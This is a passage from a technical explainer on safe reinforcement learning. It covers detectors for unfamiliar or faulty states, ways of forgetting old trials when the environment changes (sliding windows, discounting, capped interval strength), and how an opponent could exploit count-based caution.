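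The results depend heavily on the threshold. Seo and colleagues set it from held-out data so that only a small, chosen share of familiar runs would exceed it. In a simpler driving task, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Their guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not how many unfamiliar states the filter misses, which is what matters for safety.

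Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine. They scored each detector by how often it rated a faulty step as stranger than a normal step at the same point in the flight, so guessing would score 50%. Ensemble disagreement averaged 72% and a density estimate averaged 73%. When the researchers set the ensemble's threshold to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 64% of normal ones.

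The best detector, at 87%, compared the predicted next state with the one that followed. It can therefore detect a fault only after the agent has acted, whereas a safety test must give a warning beforehand. The experiment also puts disagreement between the networks at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers injected faults rather than sending the agent to unvisited places. If an engine weakens while the spacecraft is in a familiar position, there is no reason to expect the networks to disagree.

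### When the world changes

Exact counts also become unreliable when an engine weakens, because they still include trials from before the change. Brorholt and colleagues' shield, which the agent rebuilds from its own counts, assumes a static environment for this reason.

Suppose an action has caused harm in 2% of 1,000 trials, spread evenly over time, and the risk limit is 5%. Then the ice begins to thaw and the true risk jumps to 20%. An agent that weighs all its trials equally needs 200 more before its estimate reaches 5%, and an average of 40 of those trials will cause harm. Meanwhile, the required confidence keeps falling because C(n) counts these trials as experience.

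Three common remedies all make the agent forget old trials. One is a sliding window, where the agent uses only its most recent trials, here the last 100. Another is discounted counts, where each old trial has a weight of γ to the power of its age. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses both. If γ is 0.99, the weights never add up to more than 100, even if the agent takes the action at every step.

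Suilen and colleagues cap the strength of their linearly updating intervals. The strength normally grows with every batch of data, but with a cap of 100, the agent treats its whole past as at most 100 trials when the next batch arrives.

| Rule | Estimated risk after 50 new trials | New trials before the estimate reaches 5% | Expected accidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials count equally | 2.9% | 200 | 40 |
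| Window of 100 trials | 11% | 17 | 3.4 |
| Discount of 0.99 per trial | 9.1% | 19 | 3.8 |
| Strength capped at 100 | 8% | 20 | 4 |

The capped row assumes that the new trials arrive as one batch. All three remedies cut the expected number of accidents by about 90%, but an agent that can't survive its first accident gains nothing from them.

Forgetting also limits what the agent can establish. An agent with a window of 100, for example, could never retain the 299 safe trials that the Clopper–Pearson bound requires for a 1% limit. If the designer also uses the windowed count in the hyperbolic C(n), the window sets a useful floor on C, and the required confidence never falls below 47.5%.

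Capping strength can also make the interval far too narrow to reflect the agent's uncertainty. If both ends have a strength of 100 and data arrive in batches of 50, each batch shrinks the interval by a third. After 20 batches, its width is 0.03% of the original, compared with 9% if the strength had been free to grow. Yet the capped estimate is still about as noisy as an average of 250 trials. A designer who uses a cap should therefore calculate the margin separately.

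In Suilen and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to advance along a chain of 30 states, and the researchers swapped the effects of its actions partway through. The capped intervals were the only method that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and those with lower caps adapted faster. The researchers left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because their guarantee no longer holds once the probabilities change. They measured only performance, and a mistake merely sent the agent back to the start.

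The best window length depends on how often the world changes. *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (Gajane, Ortner and Auer, 2018) bounds the reward an agent loses by a sum of two terms. One grows with the window length, because the agent keeps using old data after each change, and the other shrinks, because a longer window gives better estimates. The window that balances them is proportional to the number of changes to the power −2/3, so with eight times as many changes, this window is a quarter as long.

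The formula is a poor guide to the actual window length. For 100 states, five actions, at most ten steps on average between any two states, and one change in a million steps, it gives a window of about 28 million steps, which is longer than the run. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it does not cover environments with deadly squares. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that a simple window can produce a badly distorted model, in which moving between two states seems to take far longer than it ever did in reality.

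An agent could instead keep all its data until it detects a change, then discard it and start again. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, the prediction-error detector scored 93% when the effects of actions changed a lot, but only 61% when they changed slightly. Even for the large change, its alarm took an average of 297 of the episode's remaining 334 steps to go off. The designers had set the alarm cautiously. A more sensitive one would go off sooner but cause the agent to discard good data more often.

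None of these methods detects a change in an action that the agent has stopped taking. If a dangerous action becomes safe, a cautious agent will keep avoiding it unless the old evidence expires and the agent's prior is favourable enough to allow another trial.

### When someone manipulates the count

Gajane and colleagues assume that the changes don't depend on what the agent does. An opponent could break this assumption by leaving the agent alone until its caution has relaxed. Under the hyperbolic C(n) with a 1% limit, a clean action passes after 172 trials, so an opponent who knows this can wait for trial 173. The earlier trials were not independent samples of the risk the agent now faces, because the opponent chose their outcomes. Confidence bounds that hold at all times don't help, because they also assume that the past resembles the future, and a sliding window would contain only safe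 trials. A designer who expects an opponent should limit how much harm an action can do, however many safe visits came before, and should rely on counts only for hazards that nobody controls, such as slippery ice.
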